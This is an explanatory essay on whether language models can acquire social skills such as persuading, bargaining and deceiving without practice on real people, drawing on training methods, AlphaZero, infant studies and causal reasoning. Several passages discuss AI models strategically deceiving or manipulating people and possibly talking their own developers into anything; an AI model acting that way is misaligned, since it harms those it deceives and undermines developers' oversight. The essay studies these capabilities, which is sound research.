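# Can AI learn social skills without practising on people?

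## What training is and what counts as a social skill

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A good deal of the text they write goes to people who are deciding whether to buy something, how to vote or what to offer in a negotiation. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a program can become good at dealing with people, especially at persuading, bargaining with and deceiving them. A very persuasive program would be useful to fraudsters and political campaigns, and one that could deceive its own developers would be hard to supervise. The researchers disagree partly about where the skill would come from, since people learn social skills over years of dealing with other people, while a language model learns only from its training, most of which involves no live person.

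### The stages of training

A language model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, from millions to over a trillion of them according to the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The parameters start at random values, and training means changing them. This requires a training signal, which is information about which of the model's outputs were better. Developers train a model in stages, and the signal differs from stage to stage.

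The longest stage is pretraining. The model receives text from a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training process then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it increases the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ) over all positions i in the text, where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can see, and Θ stands for the parameters. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. The resulting "base model" can only be relied on to continue text, so it may follow a question with more questions.

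Fine-tuning on examples turns the base model into one that answers prompts. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good response, and train the model to make the tokens of that response more probable. This is imitation, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that learning to reproduce prepared answers does not always give the model a grasp of what makes an answer good.

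In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes the quantity to maximise as the average reward, J = E[r(o)], where r(o) is the reward for an output o that the model produces from a prompt in a set D.

In an invented example of this loop, the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model makes four attempts, answering 408, 398, 418 and 428. A checking program gives +1 to the correct answer, 408, and −1 to each of the others. The average reward is −0.5, so the correct attempt is 1.5 above the average and each wrong one is 0.5 below it. The training process then changes the parameters to make the tokens of the correct attempt, including any working that led to the answer, more likely and the tokens of the other three less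 likely. Next time, perhaps two of the four attempts will be correct. This is a simplified version of GRPO, a method that van Duijn and colleagues describe as a standard choice for mathematics. The model can improve without being shown how to multiply, as long as it sometimes produces a right answer and there is a way to recognise it. Where no program can recognise a good answer, developers often use a reward model, a second model that predicts the score people would give.

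A model's parameters stop changing when training ends. A chatbot can use what a person told it five minutes ago because the earlier messages are still part of its input, but the conversation doesn't change the model unless the developer trains on the transcript.

### Why chess is cheap to practise

Some skills suit reinforcement learning extremely well. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented DeepMind's AlphaZero, which began with random parameters and the rules of chess. It had no human games to study, and learned by self-play, which means playing against a copy of itself.

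For every move, a search ran through 800 simulated continuations, guided by a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who would win. At the end of the game, the rules fixed the result z (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). Training then moved v, the network's forecast during the game, closer to z by shrinking (z − v)². It also moved the network's preferences among moves closer to the search's choices, so that the next search started from better guesses.

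AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second, spending 40 milliseconds on each move. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, a champion chess program built on decades of human expertise. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest.

Several features of chess made this possible. The rules are known exactly, so a computer can simulate any position without error. A game takes seconds, and its result is certain without a judge. The opponent is a copy of the learner, so it is always available, costs nothing extra and improves at the same rate, though copies are poor practice partners in some other games. A sales conversation has none of these features. Nobody can write down the rules by which a customer changes her mind, the sale may fall through three weeks later, and the customer is not a copy of the salesman. At ten minutes each, 44 million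 conversations held one after another would take more than 800 years. A chatbot company with enough users could hold that many in days by running them in parallel, but the results would still be less clear than checkmate.

### Finite runs, transfer and distribution shift

AlphaZero's skill was also very narrow. Silver and colleagues used the same general learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate copy of the system for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

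Language models are far broader, but their training is also finite, and its later stages concentrate on a few subjects. Commercial developers seldom publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, documents a complete run. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in the main part of pretraining. The version that reasons step by step then learned from about 2.25 million example prompts, of which about 72 per cent concerned mathematics, science or code. Around 76,000 prompts, or 3.4 per cent, came from a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, but another model wrote the responses for Olmo to imitate. The list of sources has no category for negotiation or persuasion. Reinforcement learning ran for 750 steps, and the whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips.

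The team later continued the reinforcement learning to 2,300 steps and stopped because it ran out of computing capacity, though scores were still rising. With the extra training, the model's score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on a test of following precise instructions but fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on a test of general chat judged by another model. More training improves whatever the reward measures, while other abilities may improve, stay the same or get worse.

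Bigger budgets allow longer runs of this kind, but no budget covers every situation that users will bring. In practice, a model therefore needs transfer, meaning success at a task, or with a partner, that was not part of training. Transfer is sometimes excellent. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning depends on it, since a relatively small set of examples can turn a text-predictor into an assistant that answers questions that were not among them. For the Olmo 3 family, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens in all the later stages combined and 5.93 trillion in pretraining, a ratio of about 1 to 130. In other cases, such as between chess and Go, there is almost no transfer.

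The usual reason for failure is distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. In the formula for reinforcement learning, J is the average reward over prompts from the set D, and a high average doesn't guarantee a high reward on prompts from elsewhere. For example, a model that has practised haggling over used cars with a courteous simulated buyer might then have to deal with a furious landlord. The subject, the other party's temperament and the consequences of a mistake are all different. Some of what the model learned will carry over, such as opening with a figure it can retreat from, and some will not. How much carries over has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the breadth of pretraining or the narrowness of the practice.

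### Predicting people and acting on them

Social skill is the ability to predict what people think and do, and to use those predictions to reach a goal. People who can do the first can usually do the second. For example, someone who can tell that a colleague is about to lose his temper will usually change the subject. Language models can have one ability without the other.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that a language model can predict an opponent's moves and still play badly against them. They had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win counted +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player who notices the pattern scores nearly a full point per round, while one who picks at random averages zero. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8 per cent of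 the time, but its own moves fell short of the best possible play by 0.97 points a round, about the same as random play. A simple algorithm that kept a table of past results fell short by only 0.08. Mixtral, another open model, still fell short by 0.64 when the researchers gave it predictions that were right 92 per cent of the time.

Theory of mind is psychologists' name for the capacity to represent what others think. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them "functional" theory of mind. They found that the base version of Llama 2 70B predicted better than the version fine-tuned for chat (96.8 against 92.1 per cent), while the chat version played somewhat better (a shortfall of 0.86 against 0.97). The difference in play is within the margin of error, so the results only hint at a pattern, but it is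 a plausible one because pretraining is practice at predicting what comes next and the later stages are practice at responding.

A newer model in the same study, a 32-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, narrowed the gap to 0.07 points a round. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese system that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Against an opponent that reacted to previous moves, however, the gap jumped to 0.91. All these models are old now, and their scores are weak evidence about current systems. *DialToM* (2026), a test based on dialogues, still uses the distinction, with separate sets of questions for inferring what is in a speaker's mind and for using that inference to forecast where the conversation goes.

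The worry about persuasive AI is about acting on people rather than predicting them, since a model could predict every voter's opinion without being able to change any of them.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

People often use "influence", "persuasion", "manipulation" and "deception" in overlapping ways. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define them as nested categories. Influence is any change one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour, including by force. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist. It can be rational, openly using evidence and argument, or it can be manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Deception is manipulation that works through a false belief.

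A woman selling a used car is persuading rationally if she shows the buyer the service history and argues that the price is fair. She is manipulating him if she truthfully mentions that another buyer is coming at five, having arranged the visit so that he has no time to think. If she has invented the other buyer, she is deceiving him. Jones and Bergen concede that these categories have no sharp boundaries. A seller who picks only the flattering facts, for example, could be arguing or manipulating. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers covertness as one way to distinguish the two, since the target of open persuasion generally knows that someone is trying to change his mind.

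Language models often state falsehoods by accident, so deception is defined here as causing someone to hold a false belief in order to reach a goal. Philosophers dispute whether a model can have goals or beliefs in the human sense, but a behavioural test avoids much of that dispute. A model is deceiving if it gives the correct mileage when honesty helps it and a wrong one when lying does, whereas a model that gets the mileage wrong in both cases is unreliable. Jones and Bergen call the selective kind "strategic deception" and use "deception" alone more loosely.

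Willingness to deceive is separate from skill at deceiving. Willingness is how readily a model tries to plant a false belief when a reward or an instruction favours it, and skill is how often the listener ends up believing it. A chatbot that refuses every request to write a scam has shown little willingness, but its skill is unknown. A model that bluffs about its lowest price and then gives the real figure two messages later is willing but unskilled. Training can change one without the other, so a model taught to refuse may still know what people will fall for. An incentive to manipulate doesn't prove skill either. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system may fail to pursue such an incentive because it had too little data, training or capacity. So if a model deceives nobody in a test, testers can't tell whether it lacked willingness or skill unless they check whether it tried.

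The question is which of these skills a model can learn, and to what level, without many trials on real people. The answer may differ between skills. Predicting what people will say is close to what a model already practises in pretraining. Choosing the remark that will move one particular person might require feedback on remarks, and a lie also has to convince a listener who may be suspicious. The level matters as much as the skill, because matching an ordinary person, matching a professional negotiator and outdoing every human could require very different amounts of practice. Evidence that a model has reached the lowest of these levels does not show that the same training would take it to the highest.

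## The argument that social skill requires practice with people

On the most sceptical view, a model that has not had many trials on real people will stay bad at persuading, bargaining and deceiving, however good it becomes at mathematics. Different writers have defended different parts of this view, and together the parts make the following argument:

1. A learner gets good at acting on people by trying things on them and seeing what happens.
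2. People are slow and costly to practise on, and nobody can copy them.
3. Building an accurate simulation of a person takes the very data that is missing.
4. So training contains no signal for social skill, and none for skill at deceiving.

The conclusion also depends on the unlisted assumption that skill at other things doesn't transfer to dealing with people. If a model that has learned to reason about code and proofs can also reason through a negotiation, it may not need a separate training signal for negotiating.

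The strong version of the conclusion is that a model without practice on people has no skill at acting on them, and the weak version is that it has no skill beyond the level found in its data. A model that bargained competently without having practised on anyone would refute the strong version but not the weak one, because it might be copying competent bargainers whose words it had read. To refute the weak version, a model would have to do better than the people in its data, and that test depends on which people it is compared with. Pretraining text can include both quarrels between strangers and the memoirs of hostage negotiators, and a model that matched each of these people at whatever he or she did best would already outdo any one of them.

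The strong version would be much more reassuring than the weak one if it were true, because a fraudster needs only ordinary social skill, applied at scale. The weak version allows for that kind of fraud and mainly casts doubt on the possibility of a system that could talk its own developers into anything.

### Learning by trying

Nicholas Kees, who writes about AI safety, comes close to the strong version. Kees argues that current models get almost no practice in dealing directly with people. They learn about people from text and from reward models built on people's preferences. This could teach a model to predict what someone will do or want, but not how to step into a situation and change it. A developer who wanted a persuasive model would need either to hire a great many people or to find a substitute that is available in bulk, such as practice on other AIs. Kees's self-described naive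 guess is that good data would be extremely expensive and good substitutes scarce, so even very advanced systems would have rather poor social skills. Kees adds that this could be wrong if general intelligence brings social skill with it, or if a model can persuade people without much social skill by knowing more than they do.

An invented example shows why prediction is not enough. In a furniture shop's records, 20 of the 100 customers who were offered a discount bought a sofa, compared with 50 of the 100 who were not. A model trained on these records will correctly predict fewer sales after a discount. But the staff offered discounts only to customers who were already walking out, and perhaps 5 of those 100 would have bought a sofa without the offer. The discount quadrupled sales among them, but this can't be learned from the records. The shop could find out directly by withholding the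 offer from some of the customers who are leaving.

An older statement of the argument comes from a 2013 forum discussion under the post *For FAI*, which asked whether people worried about advanced AI should keep using molecular nanotechnology as their example. One commenter thought an AI would find it easier to learn from experiments on molecules than from experiments on people. The commenter pointed out that children get many low-stakes attempts at dealing with others, yet very few grow up to be skilled politicians, and that people would not excuse an AI's blunders as they do a child's. The commenter guessed that an AI would have to practise on people, in which case it could take years to become a "super-negotiator". Another participant replied that the internet has many places to try things out anonymously and many written accounts of what worked.

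The commenter's claim is about delay and the highest level of skill, so it belongs with the weak version. The remark about politicians also partly counts against the argument, because if decades of daily practice leave most people mediocre, something besides practice must separate the good from the rest.

Research on infants provides better evidence that live contact matters, at least for humans. Young babies can tell apart the speech sounds of all languages, but between six and twelve months they begin to lose this ability for foreign sounds. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu tried to reverse the loss in *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (2003). Nine-month-old American infants attended twelve 25-minute laboratory sessions over four weeks, in which Mandarin speakers read to them, played with them and called them by name. A control group had the same sessions in English. Afterwards the infants heard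 one Mandarin syllable repeatedly, and were shown a mechanical toy if they turned their heads when the syllable changed to a similar one. The Mandarin group scored 65.7 per cent and the English group 56.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Two other groups got the same speakers and materials on DVD, one with picture and sound and the other with sound alone. They heard more Mandarin than the live group, an average of about 50,000 syllables compared with 33,000, but did no better than the infants who had heard only English. *Learning from others is good, with others is better*, a review of research on human learning, calls the study pioneering and treats social interaction as a critical factor in learning a language.

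The groups were small (10 infants finished the live Mandarin sessions and 11 the English ones), and the result has more than one possible explanation. On a five-point scale of attention, the live group averaged 3.53, the video group 2.79 and the sound-only group 1.48. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a review of work on infants and eye gaze, says the live speakers may have helped by keeping the babies alert, by giving richer cues about what they were referring to, or both. Kuhl's later work gives some support to the alertness explanation. In a study of infants who used a touch screen to play foreign-language clips, those with another infant beside them learned better. Kuhl's explanation, in UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018), was that a social partner raises arousal, which improves learning.

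Infants do not need a live partner for everything either. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes experiments in which infants regained their sensitivity to faces of another race by watching daily videos, and to foreign musical rhythms by hearing a CD at home. Children can also learn by watching other people interact. In *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video*, 64 toddlers saw a speaker name an object, and they were more likely to learn the word when she was talking to another adult than when she was talking to them. This held both in person and on video. *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants’ Object Encoding* reports that infants learned in the same way from watching an interaction as from taking part in one. A language model in pretraining is in roughly the same position as an onlooker, since it reads a great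 many conversations between other people.

The analogy between infants and models is weak for other reasons too. Kuhl's infants learned to hear a difference between two sounds. They weren't trying to get the speaker to do anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether trial and error is the way to learn to do that. And if the recordings failed because they bored the babies, pretraining doesn't have that problem, because it adjusts the model's parameters after every passage of text, whether or not the passage is dull. Language models have learned to write fluent Mandarin from text alone.

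Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) come closer to the question in *Once Upon a Time*, an experiment on a language model. They pretrained a small model and saved copies at different points in its training. Each copy then wrote 331,200 short stories, which a larger model scored for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward was these scores plus a bonus for length. A copy trained on 90 million words before the storytelling ended up with higher scores than a copy trained on 500 million words without feedback, so the feedback had about the same effect as 410 million more words of text. The copy trained on only 20 million words scored close to zero throughout, probably because it never wrote anything good enough to reward.

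Part of the gain may come from learning what one model scores highly, since the same model gave both the feedback and the final scores. The experiment still supports the idea that trying things teaches something that reading teaches only slowly, but because the feedback came from a program, it doesn't show that feedback has to come from people.

A few hours of feedback seems to do little for adults who are already good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite competitive debaters tried to change strangers' political opinions in text chats, at first without learning how well they had done. Then 43 of them spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them their old transcripts, how far each conversation had changed the listener's opinion, and what an AI would have said at any point. Their persuasive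 effect (the change in people's stated agreement compared with a control group) rose by 1.0 percentage point, with an uncertainty range of −0.5 to +2.5. This suggests that experts improve slowly even when they can see their results. It doesn't show that practice is useless, since eight hours is very little compared with the debaters' average of almost nine years of competition.

### The price of practice

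The table gives a rough illustration of what practice with people would cost, using numbers from studies that had other purposes. It starts from AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess; Silver and colleagues also report 24 million games of shogi and 21 million of Go. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed politics with a chatbot for nine minutes on average. In the study with the debaters, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers paid ordinary online workers £12 an hour and professional canvassers £140 an hour to act as persuaders. The table assumes that a practice partner would cost the same.

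| Conversations | Minutes each | Pay per hour | Total hours | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 9 | £12 | 6.6 million | £79 million |
| 44 million | 14 | £12 | 10.3 million | £123 million |
| 44 million | 9 | £140 | 6.6 million | £924 million |
| 56,283 | 9 | £12 | 8,400 | £101,000 |

The 6.6 million hours in the top row are about 750 years, but 100,000 people talking at the same time would complete them in 66 hours. Cost is a more serious obstacle than time, but a large AI company could afford £79 million. So cost alone doesn't make practice on people impossible, even at the scale of AlphaZero. Practice against professionals would be much more expensive, and there may not be enough of them.

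The figure of 44 million could be far too high, because AlphaZero started from random moves, whereas a language model can already hold a conversation before it starts practising. The bottom row of the table is a real case, in which Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion. Several open models became more persuasive when the reward model chose their replies from a dozen or more candidates. At the rates in the table, those conversations would have cost about as much as one well-paid employee.

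The figure could also be too low, because a system learns much less from a conversation than from a game of chess. AlphaZero's search could go back to a position and try another move, and a language model can attempt the same sum several times. But nobody can return a customer to the state she was in before she heard the first sales pitch. A developer has to try different pitches on different people, and the differences between those people make it harder to tell which pitch works better.

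People's reactions vary so much that it can take thousands of conversations to detect a small difference in persuasiveness. Suppose that changes of opinion vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, and that one opening remark is truly 1 point more persuasive than another. If n people hear each remark, the uncertainty (standard error) of the measured difference is 20 × √(2/n). To get this down to half a point, so that the true difference is twice the uncertainty, n has to be 3,200, which means 6,400 conversations to compare two remarks. Training uses conversations more efficiently, because it pools weak evidence from many different remarks and doesn't have to settle any one comparison. But the noise is still a problem, and it gets worse when the outcome that matters comes weeks after the conversation.

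The calculation also leaves out the quality of the practice. AlphaZero's opponent improved as it did, but volunteers don't get harder to convince as training goes on. A volunteer paid to chat about politics also has little to lose by changing her mind, unlike someone selling a house.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on the harm that practice can do. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the outside world limits how fast useful AI applications can be developed. They compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. In both cases a better system generated better practice data, which improved the system further. AlphaZero did this in hours, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much the amount of driving could increase from one round to the next. Narayanan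 and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever errors are costly and simulation is difficult. They add that much of what organisations know is tacit, or unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm. To go beyond existing knowledge, it would probably need to interact with people or experiment on them, and they think societies will not, and should not, allow such experiments to expand rapidly.

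Their argument concerns real-world applications in general, and it fits some social skills better than others. A bungled merger negotiation can cost a client millions, so nobody will let a model learn by bungling a thousand of them. A chatbot that fails to win a stranger over on recycling policy has cost its owner nothing. Persuading strangers online is therefore among the cheapest social skills to practise, and it is also one of those that worry people most. The speed limit would hold there only if companies had scruples about experimenting on their users or if the law stopped them. (Narayanan and Kapoor do forecast that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at talking others into acting against their own interest, but their reason is that trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible.)

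### Why a simulation needs real data

If practising on real people is too expensive or too likely to harm them, a developer could try simulated people. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that this would work. A reader had suggested that the world, like chess, follows simple rules, the laws of physics, so a computer could simulate it and practise there as AlphaZero did. Lee replies that a digital game of chess is a real game of chess, but a program that succeeds in a simulated world has solved a different and probably easier problem than succeeding in the real one.

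Lee's main example is Waymo, the self-driving car company. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When Lee wrote, Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers but still had trouble following directions from police officers. Lee thinks they had this trouble because an accurate simulation of an officer directing traffic would have to simulate his brain as well as his body. He makes the same point about running a company or negotiating a contract, where much of the difficulty is predicting other people and nobody has enough data about what is in their heads. Some of the missing facts are specific to one situation. For example, a government planning an invasion can't deduce the defending soldiers' morale from first principles, and it can't hold practice invasions to find out.

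Lee also describes a subtler problem, which is that developers can't simulate effects they don't know about. Engineers who don't know that fuel sloshing in a tank can throw a rocket off course will leave it out of their simulator, so the simulated launches won't reveal the danger. Similarly, if a developer doesn't realise that buyers grow suspicious when a seller agrees too quickly, the simulated buyers won't grow suspicious, and the model could learn to agree too quickly.

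The claim about brains goes too far. For practice, a simulated buyer only has to haggle as a real one would, whatever goes on inside it, and Lee accepts that a simulation can be useful without being perfect. He cites a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation, which could then handle a real Rubik's Cube, with some caveats. Some of the data about people also already exists. Pretraining text is a vast record of what people say to each other, and a language model trained on it can already play a buyer. Researchers can measure how faithfully it does so.

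But measuring it takes real conversations, and Lee's argument holds up well on this point. He says Waymo's simulator is as good as it is because the company has tens of millions of real miles to check it against, and he calls gathering real data "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation". Waymo also reports simulating 1,000 miles for every mile it drove. The need for real data limits what a developer can learn from simulation alone, but nearly all of the practice could still happen there.

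### What would count against the argument

Narayanan accepts that transfer between tasks could remove the speed limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025, he and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, discussed which observations would distinguish their views. Cotra asked what would follow if training on games, code and other simulated tasks began to transfer well to tasks where data is hard to collect. Narayanan replied that significant generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis", and that truly convincing simulations would be too.

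Cotra thought that AI companies were betting on this. She suggested that ten million attempts at various video games might cut the number of real-world examples a model needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. She offered these numbers as a possibility, without measurements to support them. The ratio is 1,000 to one, the same as for Waymo's miles. Applied to the AlphaZero calculation, it would reduce the number of conversations the model needs from 44 million to 44,000, at a cost of about £79,000.

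Narayanan doubted that general reasoning could make up for a poor grasp of context. He liked to play Rock, Paper, Scissors with each new model and let it move first, so he won every time. When he asked why he was so good, a model would reply that he must be skilled at reading robot minds. It failed to account for the fact that players take turns in a chat but move at the same time in the real game. The models he described are long out of date, and he said that experimental evidence could change his mind. Cotra suspected that models were held back by weakness in a few general abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. She argued that once those abilities reached human level, a model might no longer need masses of data for every new task.

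They agreed more closely on what a good test would look like. Narayanan thought the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world skill entirely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples were driving, planning a wedding and drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client. The last is largely a social skill, because a client may be upset, leave out an embarrassing fact or not know what matters. If a model that had practised only on simulated clients could still learn the relevant facts from a real one, the argument that social skill requires practice with people would be much weaker.

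Such a test is hard for outsiders to run on commercial models because, as Cotra pointed out, measuring transfer requires knowing what a model was trained on, and the companies don't publish that. If a new model negotiates well, its skill may have come from training on mathematics and code, or from many practice negotiations that its developer never mentioned.

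## What a model can learn about people from written records

Pretraining contains a signal for the predictive half of social skill, contrary to the sceptical argument that training contains no signal for social skill. People write most text for a reason, and a model that picks up the reason will predict the next word better.

Suppose a woman replying to a job offer mentions that her husband has just started work in another city, and that nine in ten people who drop such a hint go on to decline. Later in the letter she writes "After a lot of thought, I have decided to", and the next word will be either "accept" or "decline". A model's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that ignores the hint and gives each word a probability of 50 per cent gets a penalty of 0.69 either way. A model that gives "decline" 90 per cent gets 0.11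 when the writer declines and 2.30 when she accepts, an average of 0.33. Because training reduces the average penalty, it moves a model towards using the hint, even though nobody has labelled the letter "reluctant".

A DeepMind report, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, puts this in general form. The ideal prediction of the fourth word in a text is

P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) = ∫ P(x₄ | θ, x₁, x₂, x₃) P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) dθ,

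where θ stands for anything the writer knows, wants or feels that the model can't see. An ideal predictor in effect considers every possible state of mind, weights each by how well it fits the words so far, and averages the resulting predictions. Developers never carry out this calculation. They train the left-hand side directly and keep whatever improves the predictions, which could be a crude association between words or something close to a theory of the writer.

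### Predicting a person and being one

A model trained on human writing could come to understand people better than the writers do, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Most writers understand other people only moderately well, but predicting a text can be harder than writing it. If a web page lists the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves, its writer only had to multiply, while a model would have to factorise the product to predict the primes. Similarly, anyone can make a mistake, but predicting which mistake a person will make requires knowing that person very well. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as that person.

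Readers objected that a hard task doesn't guarantee good performance. Nobody could predict the internet perfectly, and how close a real model comes depends on its size and design. In reply, Yudkowsky endorsed a modest reading of the argument, that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. The same is true of chess and of calculating the digits of pi.

That still removes one reason to believe the weak version of the sceptical conclusion, that a model without practice has no skill beyond the level found in its data. But it does so only for prediction. A perfect predictor given a clumsy salesman's transcript to continue will produce more clumsy sales talk. It may represent the customer far better than the salesman did, but that knowledge won't affect the sale until a prompt or later training makes use of it.

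### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model can't learn what language means from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the intention it conveys, which is usually about something outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

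The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so it replies with the sort of praise that B used to give. When a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice, the octopus can't give any useful help. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the shop. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It never produced eight, and they argued that no model trained only on text could do the sum.

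That prediction failed quickly. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers that same year, and today's chatbots can handle both the addition and the question about the bear. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that their argument does not cover the other kinds of training today's chatbots have had. They also accepted that some text contains its own link to the world, such as computer code stored with tests that give the correct outputs. Whether these successes amount to understanding depends largely on how meaning is defined.

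In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus listens to the messages A and B send over an undersea cable, then cuts the cable and replies to A as if it were B. It later fails to help A when a bear attacks her, but its earlier success in deceiving her matters more for social skill. Bender and Koller accept that it could deceive her for some time, because small talk depends little on the physical world and A supplies most of the meaning herself. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, but it has observed A's reactions to messages. Someone who wants to persuade, flatter or mislead by text is trying to produce a certain reaction, and written records contain many examples of reactions. However, the octopus had only listened before it cut the cable, so it had never seen how anyone responded to a message of its own.

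### Observing a threat and making one

The main technical objection to learning social skill from records is based on this difference between listening and speaking, of which the furniture shop's discounts were a simple example. A model trained on transcripts learns P(reply | message), the probability of a reply given that somebody chose to send the message. But a negotiator needs the probability of the reply if she sends the message regardless of what would have led others to send it, which is written P(reply | do(message)) in the mathematics of causation.

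In an invented archive of 1,000 negotiations, half the counterparts are in a weak position and concede 70 per cent of the time, while the other half are in a strong position and concede 20 per cent of the time. Threats have no effect on whether a counterpart concedes. But the negotiators can tell which counterparts are weak, and they threaten 80 per cent of them and only 20 per cent of the strong ones.

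| Counterpart | Threatened | Conceded | Not threatened | Conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 400 | 280 (70%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Strong | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 300 (60%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |

A model that sees only threats and outcomes will learn the bottom row, in which threats appear to double the rate of concessions. As a prediction about the archive, this is exactly right. As advice it is worthless, because a negotiator who threatens at random will get concessions 45 per cent of the time whether she threatens or not. The two calculations differ only in how they weight the weak and the strong:

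- P(concession | threat) = 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%
- P(concession | do(threat)) = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

The first uses the mix of counterparts whom people chose to threaten, and the second uses the mix that exists.

The error disappears if the transcripts mention the counterpart's weakness, for example because he admits early on that he needs the money by Friday. The model can then compare threatened and unthreatened counterparts who are equally weak or equally strong. Weak counterparts concede 70 per cent of the time and strong ones 20 per cent, whether or not they are threatened. Text can therefore show the effects of actions, but only if it contains whatever the speaker was reacting to.

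A clue that is right nine times out of ten can still leave almost half of the illusory benefit of threats. Suppose the transcripts describe 90 per cent of the weak counterparts as weak, but also 10 per cent of the strong ones, and that negotiators threaten as before. Among those described as weak, concessions then follow 69 per cent of threats and occur in 55 per cent of the conversations without threats. Among the rest, the figures are 35 and 21 per cent. The apparent benefit of a threat is 14 points in both groups, down from 30. Real transcripts often leave out much more, such as a tone of voice, a phone call the day before or a rumour about the other side's finances.

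### When a model's own move becomes evidence

The negotiation example is about what a model expects before it acts. Ortega and colleagues show that the problem can get worse during the conversation, because the model's own earlier messages become part of the text it predicts from.

In the simplest case, there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert will pick a box at random, since it can't see what the expert knew. But in every recording, the opened box held the prize. After picking, the model therefore treats its guess as if it were the expert's informed choice and predicts the prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half.

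A longer example uses five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. A slightly unreliable expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model imitates this expert without knowing which machine is best. Each time it plays a machine, it multiplies its estimate of the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by six (0.6 ÷ 0.1), because experts tend to play the best one. If the machine then pays nothing, the model divides those odds by three (0.75 ÷ 0.25). A losing play therefore doubles the odds overall, and the model becomes more confident that the machine is the best.

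Ortega and colleagues ran this three times for 20 rounds each. In one run the model played a bad machine 19 times, in another it favoured a different bad machine, and in the third it found the best one. When they changed the calculation so that the model's own plays no longer counted as evidence, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

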